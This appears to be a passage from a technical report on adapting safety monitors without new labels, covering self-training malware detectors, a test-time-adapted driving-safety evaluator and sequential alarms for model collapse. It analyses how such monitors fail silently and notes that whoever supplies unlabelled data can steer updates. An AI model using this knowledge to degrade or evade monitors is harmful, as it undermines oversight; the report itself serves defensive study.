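The impossibility theorems imply that no validator can be reliable in general. A validator uses the same source labels and unlabelled target inputs as the adaptation method. If its scores always identified a good monitor, an owner could generate many candidates, keep the one with the best score, and so adapt successfully in cases where Ben-David and colleagues proved it impossible. A validator can therefore work only under some further assumption, which the owner has to identify.

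Kharuk's 2026 rule for choosing settings is to train the network several times from different random starting points and prefer the settings for which the runs agree. In every case Kharuk tried, the chosen settings performed within 25% of those that labels would have picked. The rule assumes that bad adaptation is unstable, so that wrong runs disagree. That held for the simulated showers, but it would fail in the one-dimensional counterexample if every run learned to subtract 1 from the target inputs, because the runs would agree perfectly while being wrong about every case.

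## Malware detectors that label their own training data

A malware detector is a safety monitor that scores a file, such as a phone app or a Windows program, and raises an alarm if the file looks malicious. Its inputs keep changing because legitimate software changes and malware authors try to avoid detection. Security researchers call all such changes "concept drift", including those this report calls covariate or label shift. Getting a true label means running the file in a sandbox or asking an analyst, so labels arrive late, but researchers can then use them to check how self-training would have worked on past data.

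### Five models that vote on the labels

*DroidEvolver* (2019) describes an Android malware detector that updates itself without true labels after its initial training. Five linear models each score an app by a weighted sum of its features, and the detector combines the scores into a joint verdict. If one model stops agreeing with the others, the detector treats it as out of date, leaves it out of the vote and retrains it with the joint verdicts as labels. This can work if the models go out of date at different times. But if most of them make the same mistake, the update trains any model that was still right to make it too.

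The original tests used 33,294 benign and 34,722 malicious apps, so 51% were malware. Malware is usually much rarer. It made up 4% and 7% of the two Android test sets in *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), which tested a later system. When malware is rarer, a larger share of the "malware" pseudo-labels are wrong. If a detector catches 90% of malware and flags 5% of benign apps, about 95% of its "malware" labels are right when 51% of apps are malware. When only 5% are malware, 49% of those labels are right, so the detector retrains on a "malware" class in which about half the apps are harmless.

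In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-tested DroidEvolver after correcting biases like this one. According to Alam and colleagues' summary, its performance dropped suddenly and severely because it was reinforcing its own errors. Kan and colleagues then built a repaired version, DroidEvolver++, that changed the voting and the use of pseudo-labels. When it had only pseudo-labels to learn from, it also deteriorated rapidly after a short period.

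*MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) retested DroidEvolver++ on Android apps and found an average F1 of 23.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of malware caught), so it is high only if both are. The self-training updates lowered F1 by 2.65% compared with leaving the five linear models unchanged. Most of the weakness therefore came from the models themselves, which did badly as the apps changed even without the updates.

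### How a detector poisons itself

Security researchers also call the confirmation bias that self-training can cause "self-poisoning". Suppose a detector gives each app a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and sets its threshold halfway between the average scores of apps labelled benign and apps labelled malicious. Every month it receives 80 harmless apps, which each score 20, and 20 familiar malicious apps, which each score 80, so the threshold starts at 50.

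In the first month, 20 apps from a new malware family also arrive, all scoring 45. The detector passes them and then retrains on that month's apps with the new family labelled benign. The average "benign" score rises from 20 to 25, which moves the threshold up to 52.5. Another family of 20 apps arrives in each of the next two months, while the earlier ones keep circulating:

| Month | Score of new family | Threshold in use | Malware missed with updates | Malware missed without updates |
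| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 52 | 52.5 | 40 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| 3 | 54 | 54.75 | 60 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

By the third month, the updated detector misses 75% of malware, while a detector that never updated would miss 25%. The owner can't see this from the pseudo-labels, because the detector's predictions match all of them. The mistakes also look more certain over time, because an app with a score of 45 was 5 points below the threshold in the first month and is almost 10 points below it in the third.

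The order in which the families arrive makes a big difference. If the family scoring 52 had come first, the detector would have labelled it malicious. The average "malicious" score would have dropped from 80 to 66 and the threshold from 50 to 43, low enough to catch the family scoring 45 when it arrived. Self-training can keep up with malware that changes a great deal, as long as the detector labels enough of the intermediate versions correctly.

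Self-poisoning can also cause too many false alarms, if benign files labelled as malware pull the threshold down. Alam and colleagues tested a self-training version of adaptive random forest. It flagged 91.8% of the benign files in one Windows dataset and missed 80% of the malicious files in a PDF dataset.

### When gradual change is slow enough

Kumar, Ma and Liang proved in 2020 that self-training can work if the inputs change slowly enough. In the form that Alam and colleagues give, one round of self-training satisfies

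L_new ≤ (2 / (1 − ρR)) × L_old + α* + sampling error

L_old is the classifier's loss before the inputs change, and L_new is its loss on the new inputs after retraining. The loss for one input is 1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if it is right by a clear margin, and between 0 and 1 if it is right but close to the boundary. ρ measures how far the inputs moved, and R is the limit on the size of the classifier's weights. α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new inputs. The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

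The result holds only if ρ is less than 1/R. For a linear classifier, 1/R is the smallest distance from the boundary at which an input can count as correctly classified by a clear margin. Roughly, this means such an input can't cross the boundary in a single round. The proportion of malware must also stay constant, and a good classifier must exist at every stage.

Even then, the guarantee soon becomes useless, because the multiplier on the old loss is always at least 2. If ρR is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.5. Ignoring the other two terms, an initial loss of 1% then gives a limit of 16% after three rounds and 98% after five. A detector that updates monthly would have no useful guarantee after half a year. These are upper limits, so the real loss may be much lower.

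The data in the *ADAPT* paper also violate one of the theorem's conditions, because the share of malware changes over time. In Drebin, one of the paper's two Android datasets, malware fell from 9.3% of apps in the training year to 3.9% in the test period. In the PDF dataset, it rose from 4.6% to 13.0%. The theorem helps explain why small, frequent updates can work when one large update would fail, but its guarantee doesn't apply to these detectors.

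### Different standards for malware and benign files

Alam and colleagues designed ADAPT to keep bad pseudo-labels out of training. Each month, it selects the files whose predicted labels it will use, creates synthetic variations of them, and retrains on both along with the original labelled data.

The selection uses a separate confidence threshold for each class, extending an approach from *MORPH*. On APIGraph, the other Android dataset, tuning put the benign threshold between 0.96 and 0.98 and the malware threshold between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the model. The thresholds differ because malware writers try to make their files look benign, while developers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware. Learning from a low-confidence "benign" verdict is therefore risky, whereas a low-confidence "malware" verdict is more often right and may come from a file that shows how malware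 is changing. In the example above, the family scoring 45 was close to the detector's threshold, so a strict benign standard would probably have kept it out of training. The detector would still have missed that family, but its threshold would not have risen.

Each threshold also moves with the model's average confidence in that class. If the base malware threshold is 0.70, the average confidence of this month's malware verdicts is 0.80, and the weight on that average is 0.3, the new threshold is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.70, or 0.73. If malware drifts and confidence falls, the threshold also falls, so the detector keeps learning from uncertain cases.

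Two techniques produce the synthetic files. Augmentation replaces some of a file's features with values from other files of the same class, and keeps the altered copy only if the current model still gives it the original label. Mixup blends two files and their labels, so a blend of 70% malware and 30% benign gets a label of 0.7. Training on these intermediate labels makes the model less overconfident, which makes the confidence thresholds more reliable. Over the first six months of APIGraph, removing mixup lowered a neural network's F1 from 85.2% to 81.5% but made almost no difference to XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees.

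The next table compares DroidEvolver++ with XGBoost under three conditions, using average F1 scores in percent. The "true labels" column is for XGBoost retrained on correct labels but without augmentation or mixup.

| Test set | DroidEvolver++ | XGBoost, no updates | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost with true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin (Android) | 34.7 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 42.3 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
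| BODMAS (Windows) | 90.8 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 76.9 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 60.8 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

ADAPT improved XGBoost on all five datasets. DroidEvolver++ scored below an XGBoost model that was never updated on all five, although part of that gap comes from its weaker linear models. Both Windows datasets, where about half of the test files are malware, left little room for improvement. The Android datasets have realistic shares of malware and much more drift, and on these ADAPT achieved at most about half of the improvement that true labels would have given.

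F1 hides some of what an owner would care about. Applying the average error rates to Drebin's 822 malicious and 20,106 benign test apps gives these approximate counts:

| Detector | Malware caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DroidEvolver++ | 435 | 1,580 |
| XGBoost, no updates | 283 | 133 |
| XGBoost with ADAPT | 357 | 48 |

ADAPT caught more malware than the fixed detector and raised fewer false alarms, but it still missed over half of the malware. DroidEvolver++ caught the most but raised more than three false alarms for each correct alarm. On APIGraph, ADAPT cut XGBoost's miss rate from 42.7% to 22.2% but more than doubled its false-alarm rate, from 0.97% to 2.26%. Wrong malware pseudo-labels became a bigger problem over time, especially after four years.

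The original labelled data seem to matter a lot in the long run. Alam and colleagues also tried retraining ADAPT on pseudo-labelled data alone. This still helped for the first year or so on both Android datasets, but over a longer period on APIGraph, its average F1 fell to 61.2%, below the 66.5% of XGBoost with no updates.

ADAPT also needs some later labels to choose its settings. For four of the five sets, Alam and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings and picked the best using labelled validation files, mostly from after the training period. For the Android sets, this took six months of labelled apps. An owner without later labels would have to choose settings without testing them on later files. The EMBER result is some evidence that this can work, because ADAPT improved XGBoost there with settings chosen on BODMAS, but both sets contain Windows files with the same features.

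### Using the new files to make better labels

ADAPT uses an already trained model to label the new files. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) instead uses the new files to train the model that will label them. An obvious way to do this is Ganin and colleagues' adversarial alignment, with the old files as the source and the new ones as the target. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* had already applied this method to malware, using small numbers of labelled new files.

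Without labels on new files, plain alignment can remove the information that identifies new malware. The classification loss uses only old files, and the alignment loss rewards the network for removing anything that distinguishes new files from old ones. Suppose much of the new malware contains an encryption routine that no old file has. Detecting the routine distinguishes new files from old ones but doesn't improve accuracy on old files, so training tends to remove it from the features, even if it is the best sign that a file is malicious.

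LFreeDA's first step tries to prevent this by making the network reconstruct its inputs. It converts the bytes of each Windows program into a small greyscale image. One part of the network extracts shared features for the classifier, which must not reveal whether the file is old or new. Another part extracts features specific to old or new files. A decoder must rebuild the image from both sets of features, but a penalty limits how much information the specific features can hold, so most of it has to stay in the shared features.

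This makes it harder to lose information, but it doesn't guarantee correct labels. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the monitor was wrong about every target case, yet a decoder could still rebuild each input perfectly if given one extra bit identifying the input's domain.

In the second step, the trained network predicts a label for each new file. LFreeDA keeps this pseudo-label only if the network's confidence is at least 95% and the file is not an outlier among files with the same predicted label. In tests on MB-24+, a set of Windows malware from March to December 2024, this filtering kept 61% of the files and raised pseudo-label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%.

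The third step trains a new classifier on the old labelled files and the new pseudo-labelled ones. The best version represents each program as a control-flow graph, which shows the order in which its blocks of code can run. It also uses adversarial alignment, but training on the pseudo-labels now favours keeping features that predict the new labels.

Li and Bertino trained a detector on labelled malware from March to May, updated it monthly from July to November, and tested each update on the following month's data. The detector averaged 82% accuracy and 79% F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes). Updating improved accuracy by up to 12.6% and F1 by up to 11.1% compared with making no updates. Accuracy was within 4%, and F1 within 3.4%, of the results for detectors trained on true labels for all the new files.

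That is a good result for a method with no new labels, but a small gap to full supervision doesn't mean the detector is accurate. The supervised versions reached only about 85% or 86%, and calling every file benign would score about 67%, because the test sets had roughly one malicious file for every two benign ones. The old and new data also had similar proportions of malicious and benign files, which avoids most of the accuracy loss that matching causes when base rates differ. The benign files had no dates and came from clean Windows installations with common applications, and Li and Bertino assumed benign software stayed the same. The results therefore give little evidence about false alarms on new legitimate programs.

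The reconstruction step may add only a little. On BIG-15, an easier benchmark where the new malware is a single unfamiliar cluster, the first step reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 90.0% to 91.9% for four alignment methods without reconstruction, though one of those methods had a slightly higher F1. All three steps together reached 98%.

### Where LFreeDA failed

MalwareDrift is a harder benchmark where the classifier must sort files into seven malware families and a benign class. LFreeDA reached 52.9% accuracy after all three steps, less than an adversarial method given just ten true labels per class. Filtering raised the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels to 77%, but accuracy varied widely between classes. The classes that the first step predicted badly also had the worst pseudo-labels after filtering, so the filter could not make up for a poor initial model.

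Li and Bertino attribute the failure to a shortage of unlabelled training files. Three of the families had fewer than 60 each. The first step was clearly more accurate for classes with at least 244 new files. They recommend collecting more unlabelled files, or making synthetic ones, for classes with fewer than that.

The number 244 is less well supported than its precision suggests. Li and Bertino split the eight classes at the 75th percentile of size, which left only two in the larger group, the Vbinject family with 327 files and the benign class with 250. These two classes may have been easier for reasons other than their size. Li and Bertino do say that 244 is not a definitive cutoff. An owner without labels also can't count the files in each class directly, so Li and Bertino suggest estimating the counts by clustering, which assumes that the clusters match the classes.

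### New families that look benign

LFreeDA assumes that the old and new data contain the same classes. If a detector's only classes are malicious and benign, a new malware family doesn't formally break this assumption, because its files are still malicious. But the assumption doesn't imply that the new family will look like older malware.

The recommended class size doesn't help with this either. In November 2024, MB-24+ had 1,210 malicious files from 108 families, or about 11 per family, and 54 of the families had not appeared the month before. The malicious class was well above 244 files even though a typical family was far below it. Missing every file from one average-sized family would have raised the detector's overall miss rate by less than one percentage point. The average accuracy of 82% covers both old and new families, so it could easily hide a complete failure on one of them.

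Many new families resemble known malware. Alam and colleagues tested a version of ADAPT that also names the malware family on the most common unfamiliar families in EMBER each month. This version classified between 6.6% and 9.8% of their files as benign and assigned the rest to a known malware family. A detector that only needs to raise an alarm still succeeds when it puts a malicious file in the wrong family. These miss rates would probably be higher in ordinary use, because only 9% of the training files were benign, which makes the model less likely to classify a file as benign. The model's confidence only weakly indicated whether a family was new, with an AUROC of about 0.71.

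A malware family that closely resembles benign software is a bigger problem. The detector would classify its files as benign with high confidence, and they would not be outliers among benign files. They could therefore pass ADAPT's strict threshold and both of LFreeDA's filters, and enter the next round of training labelled as benign.

*MORPH* reaches a similar conclusion about new malware families that are very different from known ones. A detector can learn such a family through self-training only if it labels at least some of the family's files correctly. Otherwise, people may have to label them. The detector is more likely to miss a whole family when new malware is scarce. EMBER has roughly 100 times as many malicious files per month as the Android set in *MORPH*, so it gives the detector more variants of each family and a better chance of catching a few. On the Android set, the detector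 will probably miss every file from a new family and leave the whole family out of training.

Whoever supplies the unlabelled files can also influence the update, so an owner can't assume that these files are a neutral sample.

A small number of true labels can help more than any of these self-training methods. When Alam and colleagues gave XGBoost true labels each month for the 50 files it classified with the least confidence, its F1 on Drebin was 81.3%, compared with 57.1% for ADAPT without new labels. Using both gave 81.7%. On APIGraph, adding ADAPT to the 50 labels cut the miss rate from 15.8% to 9.6%, so pseudo-labels can still help. But labelling only the uncertain files would not reveal a malware family that the detector classifies as benign with high confidence. To find one, the owner would also need to label a sample of the files that the detector confidently passed.

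## A driving-safety evaluator adapted on each image

The malware detectors retrained on batches of new files, but a monitor can also adapt to a single input, evaluate it, and discard the change before the next one. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) did this with a monitor for camera-controlled vehicles. In a simulated racing car, adaptation cut the miss rate on distorted images from 52.78% to 7.07% without new training labels. This is one of the clearest reported successes of label-free adaptation in a safety monitor.

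### From camera images to a verdict

The monitor predicts whether a vehicle will be safe some number of steps ahead, using recent camera images and the controller's actions but not the vehicle's position or speed. Mao and colleagues used three tasks, each with a simple definition of safety. The simulated racing car must stay on the track. The cart pole, a simulated cart balancing a pole, must keep the pole within 6 degrees of vertical. The donkey car, a small physical car with a camera, must stay in the right-hand lane.

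A world model, a network that learns how a scene changes over time, forecasts a later camera image. Its encoder compresses each camera image into 32 numbers, a forecaster predicts those numbers for a later moment, and a decoder turns the predicted numbers into an image. A second network, the evaluator, classifies the forecast image as safe or unsafe.

The evaluator learned from labelled camera images, but forecast images contain distortions that camera images don't have. The camera images are therefore the source domain and the forecasts are the target domain. Labelling many forecasts by hand would be impractical, so Mao and colleagues adapted the evaluator without labels.

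### The adaptation step

They used a method from Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, which has four steps for each image:

1. Make several altered copies of the image. Mao and colleagues used seven kinds of alteration: rotation, shear, translation, and four changes to contrast or colour.
2. Score each copy with the evaluator and average the scores.
3. Change the evaluator's weights by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.
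4. Score the original image with the new weights and output the more likely label.

Zhang and colleagues adapt the model to each image independently. When they let the changes build up over many images, the model tended to give every input the same label.

If u is the average probability of "unsafe", its entropy is

H(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u)

The entropy is highest at u = 0.5 and falls to 0 when u is 0 or 1. Its slope is ln((1 − u)/u), which is positive below 0.5 and negative above it. Lowering the entropy therefore moves u toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

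Suppose two forecast images both show the racing car leaving the track. The copies of the first have an average unsafe score of 0.45, where the slope is +0.20, so the update pushes the score towards 0. The copies of the second average 0.55, where the slope is −0.20, so the update pushes the score towards 1. With the same average scores, neither update would change if the images instead showed the car safely on the track.

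Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove a version of this for any number of classes. An entropy-lowering step applied directly to a model's class scores keeps the top class on top and widens its lead. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, which affect the scores only indirectly, so there can be exceptions, but they seem to help little. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, tested MEMO's step on image classifiers in 54 configurations, and it never improved the averaged prediction.

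The method can still help because the final verdict is on the original image, whose score may differ from those of its copies. If the original has an unsafe score of 0.40 but the copies average 0.60, the adaptation step pushes towards "unsafe" and may move the original past 0.5. This corrects the verdict if the image is in fact unsafe, but otherwise introduces an error.

A simpler option is to average the model's outputs for the copies and leave its weights alone. Zhang and colleagues compared this with MEMO on standard image benchmarks. For one robust image classifier, the error on artistic renderings of objects was 52.3% without adaptation, 49.0% with averaging and 43.8% with MEMO. On a set of especially difficult photographs, averaging did slightly better than MEMO, with an error of 68.9% against 69.8%. Mao and colleagues don't report results for averaging alone, so part of their gains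 may come from using the copies rather than from changing the weights.

The tipping point of 0.5 is also a problem for owners who consider a missed crash much worse than a false alarm, because they might raise the alarm at an unsafe score of only 0.2. An image that scores 0.30 would trigger that alarm, but adaptation pushes the score towards 0 and could take it below 0.2. Mao and colleagues always output the more likely label, so they didn't test lower thresholds.

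### Results on three tasks

For each task, Mao and colleagues hand-labelled 500 forecast images with strong distortion. They also tested 500 forecasts that mixed familiar and distorted images, and a set of normal images. For comparison, they trained a "latent evaluator", which classifies the world model's 32 numbers instead of an image and does not adapt. The table gives the miss rates, which they call false positive rates:

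| Task and images | Image evaluator | Latent evaluator | Adapted image evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing car, normal | 0.42% | 2.15% | 0.62% |
| Racing car, shifted | 52.78% | 30.82% | 7.07% |
| Racing car, mixed | 23.53% | 19.62% | 4.37% |
| Cart pole, normal | 0.53% | 0.61% | 1.34% |
| Cart pole, shifted | 21.51% | 18.34% | 16.72% |
| Cart pole, mixed | 9.88% | 7.69% | 10.03% |
| Donkey car, normal | 2.69% | 3.05% | 3.21% |
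| Donkey car, shifted | 18.25% | 11.97% | 9.15% |
| Donkey car, mixed | 6.05% | 5.32% | 5.42% |

In all three tasks, adaptation lowered the miss rate on shifted images and raised it slightly on normal images. The racing-car improvement is far too large to be noise. The cart-pole improvement is much less certain. If half of the 500 shifted images were unsafe, misses fell from about 54 to 42, and Mao and colleagues give no error bars.

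The latent evaluator is competitive with the adapted evaluator on the other two tasks, the cart pole and the donkey car. In both, it achieved about two thirds of the adapted evaluator's improvement on shifted images and had the lowest miss rate of the three evaluators on mixed images. An owner of either system might do nearly as well by skipping adaptation and classifying the compressed numbers.

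### The missing false-alarm rates

A monitor can reduce its misses simply by raising more alarms, so the false-alarm rate matters too. Mao and colleagues don't report it, but their F1 scores, which treat "safe" as the positive class, put limits on it. Write a for the false-alarm rate, m for the miss rate, and r for the number of unsafe images per safe image. The definition of F1 then gives

1 − a = (1 + mr) × F1 / (2 − F1)

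The paper doesn't give r, but a can't be negative, which limits how large r can be. On normal racing-car images, F1 fell from 99.56% to 97.13% after adaptation. For any possible r, the false-alarm rate was therefore below 1% before adaptation and between 4% and 6% after it.

Mao and colleagues say that adaptation lost almost no performance on normal data. That is a fair description of the F1 scores, but the extra false alarms could matter a lot on the road. Suppose 1% of images in normal driving are unsafe and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. The share of alarms that are correct then falls from 67% to 17%. If each alarm triggers the brakes, the car will brake unnecessarily about ten times as often. The same calculation gives much smaller changes on normal images for the cart pole and the donkey car.

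On the shifted racing-car images, the adapted evaluator caught 93% of unsafe ones but must also have flagged between 21% and 31% of safe ones. Adaptation raised this false-alarm rate if more than about 52% of the images were unsafe, and lowered it if the share was smaller.

### Alterations that change the right answer

MEMO assumes that all copies of an image have the same correct label. This is reasonable for recognising objects, since a slightly rotated image of a dog still shows a dog. But the cart pole is unsafe when its angle passes 6 degrees. Rotating an image by 3 degrees can turn a safe pole at 5 degrees into an unsafe one at 8, and shearing the image also changes the angle. Averaging over such copies blurs the distinction between safe and unsafe angles, which is the only one the evaluator has to make.

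Adaptation helped the cart pole least. Its miss rate on shifted images fell by 22% of its original value, compared with 87% for the racing car and 50% for the donkey car. The rotations and shears may be part of the reason, but Mao and colleagues didn't test the alterations separately.

The list of alterations is the only part of the adaptation step that depends on the safety intent, because it specifies which image changes should not affect the verdict. An owner can check the list before deployment without any target labels. For the cart pole, the definition of safety alone rules out rotation. For other tasks, people can look at altered copies of labelled source images and remove from the list any alteration that changes the correct label.

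### Distorted images and new situations

Mao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In the first, the vehicle is in a familiar situation but the world model produces a distorted image of it. In the second, the vehicle's movement is unlike anything in the training data. They say their adaptation addresses only the first kind.

Stronger gravity or a longer pole would change how a cart-pole moves. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) made both changes to their simulation in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. A world model trained only on normal gravity might forecast an image of an upright pole when the real one is about to fall. The evaluator would be correct to call that image safe, and making the evaluator more confident would not fix the forecast.

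Even without such changes, the pipeline with the best F1 scores on the racing car missed 18% of unsafe cases when forecasting 60 steps ahead and 36% when forecasting 180 steps ahead. Mao and colleagues don't report how much adaptation changes these miss rates for the whole pipeline.

They rely on the predicted probability becoming less certain in new situations. Later work from the same laboratory casts doubt on this. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* tested a camera-based predictor on a physical donkey car under four disturbances. The entropy of the predictions separated disturbed from normal images with an average AUROC of only 0.543. The world model's error in reconstructing the camera image was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.830. This time the researchers kept the predictor's weights fixed. They averaged its scores over altered copies of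 each image and lowered its confidence when the anomaly signals were high. This cut the average calibration error from 27.4% to 11.6%. But lowering confidence only moves a score towards 0.5, so it can't change a verdict at that threshold.

### A guarantee for a different predictor

Mao and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee from conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration data to put an error band around the predicted probabilities. They aimed for bands that contain the true calibration error at least 95% of the time. Average coverage on test data was 96.24% for the racing car, 96.09% for the cart pole and 98.52% for the donkey car.

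These figures are for a predictor that estimates a probability directly from camera images, without forecasting an image or adapting to it. Mao and colleagues don't report coverage for the adapted evaluator. An owner could calibrate it by running the same adaptation on every calibration image, since adaptation that restarts for each image is a fixed procedure. The guarantee would still require the calibration and test data to come from the same distribution, and in a new situation they don't. The band widths are also set in advance for each range of predicted probability, so an unfamiliar situation gets a wider band only if it moves the prediction into a range with a wider band.

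Lin and colleagues avoid the same-distribution assumption with adaptive conformal prediction, which widens or narrows its bands after checking each prediction against what happened, and so needs a steady supply of true outcomes. Their monitor assumes error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state and any obstacles, whereas Mao and colleagues' monitor has only a camera. If a vehicle has another sensor that can measure the outcome, that sensor can supply the true outcomes automatically a few moments after each prediction.

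### The cost of checking

Mao and colleagues needed hand labels to find that adaptation helped the racing car far more than the cart pole. They could not have learned this from entropy, which falls whether an update is right or wrong.

Those labels may not take long to produce. The researchers labelled more than 10,000 donkey-car images in about 5 to 10 hours, including corrections. At that rate, 500 forecast images would take 15 to 30 minutes, although distorted images may be slower to judge. The same 500 labels could also give the false-alarm rate and show whether plain averaging or a latent evaluator would have worked just as well.

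## An alarm for models that adapt on unlabelled streams

The driving-safety evaluator discarded each update before it processed the next image. Most test-time adaptation methods keep their updates, so errors can build up over a long stream. In the worst case the model collapses, which means it gives almost every input one of the same few labels and its accuracy falls close to zero. The owner gets no warning, because the stream is unlabelled and the model can be very confident in its wrong answers.

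Researchers first tested Tent, the entropy-minimising method from 2020, on one type of image corruption at a time, restarting from the original model for each type. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, ran Tent and several later methods on much longer streams. Each stream had 7.5 million images from 1,000 classes, with one corruption slowly fading out as another faded in. The table gives average accuracy in percent on these streams, at three levels of difficulty, and on an older benchmark a tenth as long:

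| Method | Short stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the short stream, CoTTA and ETA both did far better than a model that never adapted, so their problem showed up only on the long streams, where CoTTA fell below that model on all three and ETA on two. RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 updates. This works because ETA needs only about 200 updates to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, so it recovers quickly after each reset. Still, accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that no single interval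 is likely to suit every stream.

Some newer methods have the same weakness. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) re-tested methods from 2022 to 2025 on the long streams. PALM, from 2025, averaged 1.6% accuracy on the easy streams, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted model. ROID, from 2024, beat the unadapted model at all three difficulty levels. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in any of three methods, including Tent, over a stream of 256 batches. That is reassuring for short deployments, but the streams in *RDumb* lasted for about 117,000 batches.

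Warning signs inside the model are unreliable. Press and colleagues found that the network's weights grow during entropy minimisation, but they grew rapidly only after accuracy had collapsed. A method called SAR restores earlier weights when average entropy falls below 0.2. In one test in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), SAR's accuracy fell to 13.9% without triggering this safeguard. Lim and colleagues instead reset part of the network when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than usual, which raised ROID's accuracy on the hard streams from 12.5% to 22.2%. They acknowledge that, without labels, nobody can tell a collapsed model from a stream that really contains few classes. A chat monitor that had collapsed to labelling everything "safe" would look the same as a working monitor in a week with no unsafe chats.

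### Testing for harm with labels

An owner wants to know whether the model's errors have increased, which is a different question from whether its inputs have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm for this that uses true labels from the target domain. It tracks the model's risk, meaning its expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The test has four steps:

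1. Use labelled source data to compute an upper confidence bound, U, on the source risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how much extra risk is acceptable.
3. As labels arrive from the stream, keep updating a lower confidence bound, L, on the average risk since deployment (the running risk).
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

If U is 10% and ε is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the owner can be confident that the running error rate is above 15%.

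An ordinary confidence bound won't work in step 3, because it is valid for only one look at a sample of fixed size. If an owner tests fresh data every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Re-testing a growing pool of data has the same problem, although the false alarms build up more slowly. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable.

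Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. The owner can therefore check after every label and stop at any time. One way to build such a sequence is through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that a model's error rate is above 10%. After each labelled prediction, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2.8 if the model was wrong and by 0.8 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. Reaching $20 therefore rules out an error rate of 10% or less at the 5% level. To get a lower bound on the error rate, the owner runs a game like this for every possible rate and takes the lowest one not ruled out.

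Small increases in risk take far more labels to detect than large ones. If c is the error rate being tested, r is the true rate and A is the target winnings, the best bets need about ln(A)/h labels, where

h = r ln(r/c) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − c))

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses this quantity to measure detection delay. With c at 10% and A at 20, detecting an error rate of 30% takes about 20 labels, while detecting one of 15% takes about 245. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) also finds that the expected delay varies inversely with how much a shift raises the risk.

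The betting method assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the stream. When the error rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence that bounds its running average. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chance that U is wrong plus the chance that L is ever wrong. This holds for any type of shift. In a test on handwritten digits, they set the alarm to detect a 10% rise in error. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered the alarm, though people might consider that the mildest change.

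A running average can react slowly when a model fails after a long period of good performance. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for its first 1,000 predictions and a 50% error rate after that. The running error rate doesn't pass 15% until 143 predictions after the failure, and the statistical delay adds to this. If the model fails after 10,000 good predictions, passing 15% takes over 1,400 more.

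The choice of loss also matters for safety monitors. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a monitor that has collapsed to labelling every message "safe" has an error rate of only 1%. An alarm with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would never detect this, even with a label for every message. The owner would have to track the miss rate instead, which takes many more labels.

### Replacing the labels with a proxy

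*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the stream's labels with a second model that estimates the size of the first model's error on each input. Because these estimates were poor, the method uses labelled source data to find a threshold that roughly separates large errors from small ones. It then tracks the share of new inputs whose estimated error exceeds that threshold, rather than the average estimate.

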